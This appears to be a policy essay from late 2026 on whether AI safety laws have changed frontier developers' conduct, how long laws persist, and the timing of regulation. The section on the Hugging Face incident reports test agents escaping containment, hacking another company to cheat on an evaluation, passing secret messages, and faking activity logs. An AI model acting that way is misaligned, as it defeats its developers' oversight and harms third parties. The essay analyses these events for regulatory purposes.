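Much of what California's SB 53 requires was already common practice among the leading developers. In the statute, the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made published frameworks an industry practice, although not all of them reported enough. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described it as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law to create "a level playing field". These companies' frameworks are therefore poor evidence that the law changed their conduct.

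SB 53 could still affect companies that used to publish less than the leaders, and it makes it harder for the leaders to back out of their commitments unnoticed. For example, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after its models escaped from a test environment, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). If the changes to its framework are material, SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and justify them within 30 days, which it might have done anyway.

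The first public dispute over compliance began in February, about a month after the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the commitments were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the lapse especially embarrassing because the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not say whether it would investigate.

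This dispute shows that under SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity. It doesn't show that the threat of a penalty made anyone safer, since OpenAI released the model and stood by its decision.

Another California law, AB 2013, provides better evidence of a change in conduct. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. LawAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted the disclosures, while xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A company is unlikely to sue over a duty to do what it would have done anyway, so the law evidently requires something new of xAI. Disclosure laws can therefore change what companies publish, but a summary of training data does very little to make a dangerous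 model safer.

It is harder to tell whether Europe's rules have changed developers' conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The companies that signed all had some kind of safety framework already, so it is unclear from their signatures how much they had to change. The Commission gained the power to fine them only four months ago, and no fine under these rules or SB 53 appears to have become public.

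Part of the evidence is also secret. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. Until then, if developers have reported nothing, outsiders can't tell whether nothing reportable happened or developers ignored the law. Mission Local reports that at a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

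### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. They reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that they were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents had been leaving each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

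The Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, though it seems to be just the kind of event that a law on frontier models should bring to light. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, tampering with or theft of a model and loss of control over one, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an incident on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the attack, and no estimate of the damage came close to $1 billion.

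The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. One could argue that this qualified, since OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive the company. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings, but the office later defended the law's narrow scope and said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

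Newsom's spokesperson responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Each year, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the three definitions that determine who has to comply: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The recommendations do not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so widening it depends on the legislature deciding to act.

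OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards. These voluntary disclosures were incomplete, so they do not show that mandatory reporting is unnecessary. Reuters later connected OpenAI with an incident in May that the company had not made public, in which agents had taken over a German website. OpenAI also limited what METR and Redwood Research, another research group, could investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

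A stricter reporting rule might therefore have helped. If California had required developers to report any serious escape during testing, OpenAI might have had to disclose the May incident about two months before the Hugging Face attack. Officials or other companies could then have asked whether OpenAI's test environments were secure. But a deadline that begins when a company discovers an incident does not help while the company is unaware of it. OpenAI did not notice the July attack until Hugging Face reported it days later.

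The same limitation applies to claims about SB 1047. Wiener believes the vetoed bill would have covered the attack, and Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI thinks its audits could have helped prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. Audits might well have found weaknesses in the test environment. A shutdown mechanism would have been less useful, since nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down. Wiener is also defending his own bill, and was running for Congress when he made the claim.

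### What changed after the attack

OpenAI did change its conduct after the attack. Fortune reports that less than a month later, the company judged that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. Strengthening security for training and testing took "substantial engineering work". OpenAI also lists better isolation of research systems, monitoring of everything Astra does (including its written reasoning), and a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

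These are the kinds of safeguards that a frontier-model law is supposed to produce, and the pause shows that a company can delay its own work when it considers a model dangerous. But the attack is a much more obvious cause than SB 53, which the attack didn't trigger. The law may have had some influence on the pause, because Astra had reached what OpenAI called a critical safety threshold, and the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework once a model reaches a threshold that calls for extra safeguards. OpenAI would have had strong commercial reasons to secure the model anyway, since it could have lost customers and faced more investigations after another attack.

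The attack also changed OpenAI's position on regulation. Constantin reports that the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The extension would require developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company supports four further bills, one of which would create a framework for independent safety assessments.

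This is some evidence that a warning shot can build support for a stronger law. It also shows how a weak law can help, because there was already a statute to amend and an office to receive reports. OpenAI's proposal is narrow. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that deceived its developer without breaking into another organisation. Companies that have already paid for expensive safeguards also have a commercial reason to want competitors to pay for them.

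### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims. The first is that how OpenAI develops and tests models is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs a whole community. The second is that the company deceived the public and its users by promising strict controls and constant oversight that it did not provide.

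Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out protections while it experimented with models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties.

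OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, saying the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

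The suit rests on laws much older than the AI industry, not on SB 53. The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but Bonta's opening account of the case is about unsafe testing and misleading assurances, which the state could have challenged even if SB 53 had never passed.

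His choice of law is understandable, because under the older laws a judge can order a company to change what it does. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws remain available because SB 53's duties add to those in other laws.

Supporters of a new AI law should therefore compare it with existing law rather than with no law at all. If a court could use nuisance law to make OpenAI secure its test environments, a statute requiring the same thing would add less than it seems to. A statute would still have several advantages over a lawsuit. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, and the case could take years. A judgment would bind only OpenAI, although its competitors would take notice. A statute can set the same standard for every developer before anyone is harmed,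 which matters most for disasters that leave no one able to sue.

A statute can also specify in advance what information officials are entitled to. California learned of the 80 losses of control through an investigation, and it is still fighting to obtain documents in that investigation. If SB 53 had covered losses of control during testing, the state could have learned of them as they happened. SB 53 may also help prosecutors in deception cases, because it requires companies to make public statements about safety that a court can compare with their conduct.

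The suit would make sense even to someone who dismisses the danger of extinction, because its claims depend on a break-in that has already happened and on promises that Bonta says OpenAI broke. He objects that the company's statements and press coverage have evoked "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI, when in his view the attack was a foreseeable result of unsafe testing. His complaint does also quote current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control.

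Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued under the same Unfair Competition Law, but their case relies much more on future catastrophe. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. They list past accidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. They also cite the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

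An order to stop development at all five companies would change their conduct far more than SB 53 has. It would also be a very broad remedy for a judge to base on a general law on business practices. Past accidents could justify orders to secure test environments, but a ban on further development depends on the claim that much worse accidents are coming and that less drastic measures won't prevent them.

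### A withdrawal without a new statute

The Trump administration's export controls had the strongest effect of any government action on a frontier developer this year, forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Commerce Department applied the controls to the company's two most advanced models on 12 June, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

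There is little doubt that Anthropic, which had already released the models, would have kept them available if the government had not intervened. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and an executive order that month had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result was nonetheless a licensing system in practice.

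The episode is good evidence that governments can make a leading developer withdraw a product quickly, but much weaker evidence that the withdrawal reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic still had the models, and customers regained access within three weeks. Whether the delay made anyone safer depends on what the company or the government fixed in the meantime.

Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety law. Officials can use them to restrict foreign access, but they were not designed to make developers test a model, protect the public from accidents at home or decide whether a training run should go ahead. Other companies also can't learn from them which safety tests their models have to pass. A statute could set those tests in advance and require officials to give reasons for blocking a model, so that developers would know what to fix before release.

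## How long a law lasts, and whether acting now differs from acting later

The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. A statute usually lasts longer, but a law passed today can affect a later catastrophe only if it, or something that grew out of it, is in force when dangerous systems arrive, and only if the legislature would not otherwise have passed it in time. If Congress would otherwise pass the same law two years from now, passing it today makes a difference for two years, even if the law remains in force for a century.

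### How long narrow victories last

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford University, measured both conditions together. The abstract of his study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes it as the first systematic evidence on how long policy choices matter. He took more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900 and checked whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later decades.

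Freitas-Groff compared only referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which is usually 50%. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading. But a proposal that won 50.4% of the vote was hardly more popular than one that won 49.6%, and small accidents could have changed either result. If the two groups later differ, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

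After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals passed later, mostly within the first few decades, and after that the gap between the groups closed very slowly. So out of every 100 narrow victories, roughly 40 produced a policy that would otherwise have been missing a century later, nearly 40 produced one that the state would have adopted anyway, and the rest produced one that was no longer in force.

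Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of winning a policy change has a half-life of about 50 years, and that the average gain is 100 years or more of the policy because the effect fades more slowly after the first decades. This is much longer than many people expected. Advocacy groups often assume that a win is worth about five extra years of the policy.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used a similar method to study local referendums on preserving land. Towns where a referendum narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than towns where one narrowly succeeded. Defeat was often temporary, but counting the original vote, the towns where it failed still passed about 0.72 fewer referendums on average.

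Freitas-Groff's data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention. A referendum happens when interest in its subject is unusually high, and afterwards interest falls back, so few people campaign to repeal what passed or revive what failed. He found no sign that voters changed their minds once they had lived with a policy, or that passing a policy built support for it. Persistence was also similar across subjects, for left-wing and right-wing policies, and for measures with large and small budgets.

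Even a half-life of 50 years is short by longtermist standards. It means a decay of about 1.4% per year, more than twice the highest rate at which work on existential risk still beat health programmes in the steady-state version of Tarsney's model. A longtermist therefore can't rely on a statute lasting into the distant future, and has to argue instead that it would get humanity through a dangerous period.

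For that purpose, the first ten years matter more than the hundredth. The gap between the two groups was 100 percentage points on the day of the vote and still more than 40 points after 20 years. If the gap shrank steadily, a narrow victory added about eight and a half years of the policy in the first ten. If it shrank mostly early on, the victory added fewer.

### Why AI laws may persist less

Freitas-Groff found few characteristics that predicted whether a policy would persist, but public attention was one of them. Policies that received more news coverage before the election, or that directly affected more people, persisted moderately less. AI clearly attracts the kind of attention associated with lower persistence, since Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. When so many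 people want a law, a defeated bill is likely to be followed by another, and opponents of a law that passes are likely to keep trying to weaken it.

Wide support has a similar effect. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passing a citizens' initiative with more than 55% support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because such a proposal would probably have passed eventually.

Negotiable policies that fail also tend to come back in a weaker form. A ban on a particular trap or cage either passes or doesn't, but legislators can set a tax at any rate. Freitas-Groff noticed that tax proposals and bills in Congress that failed often passed later in a diluted version. AI laws are highly negotiable because they consist of thresholds, deadlines, fines and audit duties. California's SB 1047 failed in 2024, and SB 53 passed a year later without the shutdown and audit requirements.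 New York kept the RAISE Act but cut its maximum fines by 90%. Signing SB 1047 would therefore have given California a stronger law about a year earlier, but the state would have had a law either way.

Technology can also make a law irrelevant while it is still in force. The American frontier laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that each year developers needed a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of capability (an invented rate). In two years, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵, and the laws would not cover it. Freitas-Groff's main result doesn't rule this out. He suggests that policies are now so persistent politically that technological change may be the more important limit on their effects, and he mentions transformative AI as something that could upend these policies.

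His evidence comes mostly from state referendums. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but none of these samples includes a law on a technology that was changing every few months. It seems reasonable to expect that an AI law that passes will probably survive in some form for several years, but much less reasonable to expect the form its supporters wanted.

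### Preemption and postponement

A law can also lose its force without being repealed. In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but Congress has continued to consider the idea.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, as one that would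 be overridden. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" instead, but the draft itself did not make that distinction.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. That is a fair description of the effect on a state that wants stricter rules. But the draft would also have replaced much of what it removed. It included the main features of SB 53, such as the $500 million revenue threshold and the definition of a catastrophic risk, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Its maximum penalty was $1 million per day, or up to $30 million for a company that broke the rules for a month, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

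Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the draft would write existing federal programmes into law. Whether preemption reduces protection therefore depends on what replaces the state laws and how soon dangerous systems arrive. Three years is short by the standard of Freitas-Groff's data, but long for people who expect recursive self-improvement by 2027, because states would be unable to regulate development during the years those people consider critical.

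The June draft was open for comment and was never a formal bill. On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and someone will have to reintroduce it.

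The Senate's version is stricter but at an earlier stage. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

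Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned before the August recess, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. This is a rare visible case of a legislator with limited time putting a law against present harm ahead of another kind of AI law. In September he said that the committee might still hold a session. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced pressure from within the House as well, but McDaniel (2026) judged in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that a law might not come quickly. Amodei was still asking for a law in November.

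In Europe, the main threat has been postponement. The AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not propose a similar delay for the duties on models with systemic risk, which had started in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses had the clearest present benefits, so people who value the Act for those benefits lose more from such a delay than people who value it as protection against catastrophe.

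If the harm is continuous, postponing a policy by 16 months means 16 months of lost protection that cannot be recovered later, even though the delay is short compared with the decades the policy may last.

### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

Supporters of weak AI laws often hope that legislators who have accepted one will find a stricter one easier to accept. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, called the foot-in-the-door technique. In the best-known experiment, by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser in 1966, researchers asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Only about 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject.

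Later experiments were much less impressive. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of many of them in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983). They found a small effect overall, and nearly half the studies found no effect or one in the wrong direction. The usual explanation for the effect is that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as supporters of the cause. Legislators may do the same, but they also face lobbyists, elections and colleagues who think the problem has already been dealt with.

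Evidence about actual policies is more relevant but not much stronger. Freitas-Groff looked for signs that passing a policy led to further steps or a backlash, and found only slight ones. He could see changes to the same policy, such as whether a ban on one kind of cage for hens led to a ban on roomier cages, but not whether it made other animal welfare laws more likely.

The history of AI law offers some support for the idea. Obernolte and Trahan copied definitions from SB 53 and attached a larger penalty to them. OpenAI has also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training. But a weak law can also become the model for a national standard that forbids states to adopt anything stronger, which is Carson's complaint.

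The incidents of 2026 provide a better test, since a warning shot is supposed to turn a weak law into a strong one. The FRONTIER Act followed two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, but its sponsors had released an earlier draft in June, so the attack can hardly have produced the bill. By September, Senate negotiators were considering a power to block releases, well beyond the publication and auditing duties that the House had discussed before the attack.

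Different people wrote the two proposals, and Cruz said he aimed to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes, not to stop agents from escaping during tests, so the proposals may not be the escalation they appear to be. The incidents have so far led to stronger proposals but no federal statute. They show only that a warning shot can change what legislators are willing to discuss.

### The Collingridge dilemma

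If laws can be weak, overridden or overtaken by technology, a legislature might do better to wait until it knows what to write. David Collingridge described this problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

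*The right way to regulate AI*, in the Oman Observer, gives a good example of slow regulation, although the article uses it to argue that fears of AI should be based on more than speculation. Thomas Midgley invented both a lead additive that made car engines run smoothly and Freon, a chemical for refrigerators. The additive poisoned people, and Freon's chemical family damaged the ozone layer. Governments took decades to ban both, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

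AI makes both sides of the dilemma worse. Legislators who wrote a law in 2023 could not have learned from the break-ins of 2026. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A permanent takeover by an AI system would be the extreme case, because people would learn about the harm too late to do anything about it.

An example with invented figures shows what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe is spread evenly over the next ten years, and that a law passed now would remove 10% of it. If the legislature waits three years, it will know enough to write a law that removes 15% of the remaining risk. Since 70% of the original risk would remain by then, waiting removes 10.5% of the total, which is slightly better than acting now.

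The advantage of waiting is easily lost. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the later law never passes, waiting removes only about 9.5% on average. The legislature could also pass the weaker law now and improve it in three years, which would remove 13.5%. Even if the later law were certain to pass, acting now would be better as long as the first law had more than about a one-in-seven chance of being upgraded.

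So the main argument for waiting has to be that a bad early law would block a better one. Freitas-Groff's findings make this a real concern, because once attention moves away from a law, people are less likely to repeal it or fix its mistakes. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For an AI law, that favours expiry dates, scheduled reviews and reporting duties over a detailed list of technical requirements. But an expiry date also makes a law easier for opponents to end, since they only have to prevent its renewal.

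### Two economic models of delay

Economists have modelled the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Delaying adoption usually requires a law, so a model that favours delay tends to support passing a law sooner.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which would be a disaster. The sectors already using it would then suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some couldn't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

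In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After *t* quiet years, the chance that it is still ahead is

0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) / (0.8 + 0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*)),

which comes to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain that year exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes that year, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back, which is one half, and by the value of everything it would then lose.

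Suppose the annual damage in a sector would be three times its output, and the new technology improves by 2.6% per year while the old one improves by 2%. After 20 years without a disaster, switching to the new technology would raise the sector's output by about 13%, but the expected loss would be about 44% of output. After 40 years, the gain would be about 27% and the expected loss about 19%. The sector should therefore switch after roughly 35 years. Sectors with less potential damage relative to output should switch first, and every sector should be using the new technology after about 40 years.

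If the new technology improves by 3.8% per year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, faster improvement justifies slower adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when its benefits keep growing quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small part. This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

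Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government that knew the damage in each sector could correct this with a separate tax on each one. Otherwise, it could let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until more time had passed without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some policy of this kind improves on no regulation as long as firms in every sector ignore part of the harm. They compare it to the EU's rules for high-risk uses.

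The model supports use-based laws better than frontier-model laws because it assumes that the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, and does no harm until a sector adopts it. The second assumption doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, which came from systems that OpenAI was still testing. The model also treats a disaster as a loss of output in an economy that carries on, which describes extinction poorly. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so the 40-year path is an illustration rather than a recommendation.

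Its most disputed assumption is that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024) shows that the conclusion can reverse if people learn about harms mainly by using the technology. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harms, so faster adoption may be better, especially if people can stop using the technology when something goes wrong.

Which model fits depends on the harm. People could learn how often hiring software discriminates only by looking at how it treats real applicants, and a regulator can order an employer to stop using the software. Gans is probably right that some early use is worthwhile for that kind of harm, provided the law requires someone to collect the evidence. But learning by use could be fatal with a system that might take permanent control. Developers can learn some things by testing such a system in isolation, though last summer's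 escapes showed that testing can carry some of the same risks as use.

In a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) considers two competing lines of research, one of which might prove harmful. He finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, can work better than restrictions imposed in advance, although the best approach depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. This is a good reason to prefer liability to licensing, but only for harms that a company could pay for.

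### What delay costs people now alive

A law that slows AI could also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, every year of delay would result in up to 62 million preventable deaths.

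His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

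which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the remaining lifespan only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

In practice, people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. The table gives some of the waits Bostrom calculates for different starting risks and different shares of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. The middle column discounts later years of life by 3% a year.

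| Risk at the start | 10% of risk removed per year | The same, with discounting | 50% of risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years |

These numbers come from comparing what a year's wait gains with what it loses. Let *p* be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, *s* the share of that risk that a year of research removes, and *m* the share of people who die in a year. Waiting another year raises everyone's chance of surviving the launch by *p* × *s*. But a share *m* × (1 − *p*) of the population would die during that year and would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting is worthwhile, roughly, while the gain is larger than the loss. With *s* at 10% and *m* at 2.5%, launching becomes the better choice in the model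 once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

Bostrom gets the 2.5% figure by assuming a constant death rate for people with an average of 40 years left, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later. Sixty-two million people die each year, about 0.76% of the world's population. At that rate, the same reasoning favors waiting until the risk has fallen to about 6% or 7%. Starting from a risk of 20%, that would take roughly ten years instead of eight months, or somewhat less than ten because death rates rise as people age. The case for haste is therefore weaker than it appears from the table, even if one accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about the benefits.

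People also have different interests in the timing. An 85-year-old may reasonably prefer an early launch, since they would probably die before one ten years away, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the sick, old and poor would shorten the best timeline further. Häggström, who is 58, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

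*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Including them would usually favour much longer waits, because even a small reduction in risk would then outweigh many years of delay. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic thought its calculation assumed away nearly every moral and practical problem and had almost no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he would not defend a focus on existing people as the correct view overall, but thought it could be one component of a better one.

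This calculation matters most to people who defend AI law on the ground that it protects people alive today. They have to count the lives lost because of a delay as well as the lives it saves from catastrophe. Most present AI laws barely slow development, so the objection hardly applies to them. It is much more serious for a long pause, and how serious depends on how likely superintelligence is to extend people's lives and how quickly research is reducing the danger.

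Bostrom's more detailed models also affect which kind of law would be useful. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a sufficiently advanced system exists, when researchers can examine it instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. The pause should last longer if tests reveal danger.

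Somebody would need the authority to impose such a pause on every developer at once, and to extend it if the tests went badly. Senate negotiators have spent months on a bill that would grant part of that authority and have not agreed on who should run the tests. If legislators started this work only after the dangerous system appeared, they could easily use up the whole pause. So even someone who does not want the government to use this power yet has a reason to support creating it early.

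## How a law could fail or raise the risk

A government with the power to pause AI development could misuse that power, and even a modest law can change behaviour in ways its drafters did not intend. Some of these changes would only cancel the law's effect on catastrophic risk, but others would leave people in more danger than having no law would.

### Development moves elsewhere

A common objection is that strict rules drive AI development to places with weaker ones. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) calls this regulatory flight, meaning that organisations choose not to develop a technology in a region because its rules are stricter. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage" and argued that even modest compliance duties could harm national security by slowing progress.

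The danger grows if the work goes to less careful developers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law makes frontier work that stays in the country 20% less risky but doubles the risk of any work that moves abroad. If 5% of the work moves, the total risk still falls by 14%. If more than a sixth of it moves, the law raises the risk.

How easily a company can escape a law depends on what the law covers. A developer that trains its models outside the EU must still follow EU rules to sell them there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) sees a greater risk for Britain, because a company loses little by leaving a small market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* doubts that companies have a lawless place to go, and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. If companies were leaving because of regulation, they would change where they train models and employ researchers. A delayed product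 launch in Europe does not show that a company has moved its development.

Work can also move to domestic companies that the law doesn't cover. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that firms may design around rules in ways that preserve the risk and make it harder to see. Models trained just below a legal threshold would be a sign of this. A pause has a similar weakness across countries. *We're not ready* warns that campaigning for a pause now might produce only a partial one, which would bind developers in some countries and leave others free to continue.

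### Strong models stay inside companies

If a law applies only when a company releases a model, the company has a reason to keep its best models to itself. It could still use them to build their successors, while outside researchers would have less chance to find their faults. Unreleased models can also do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

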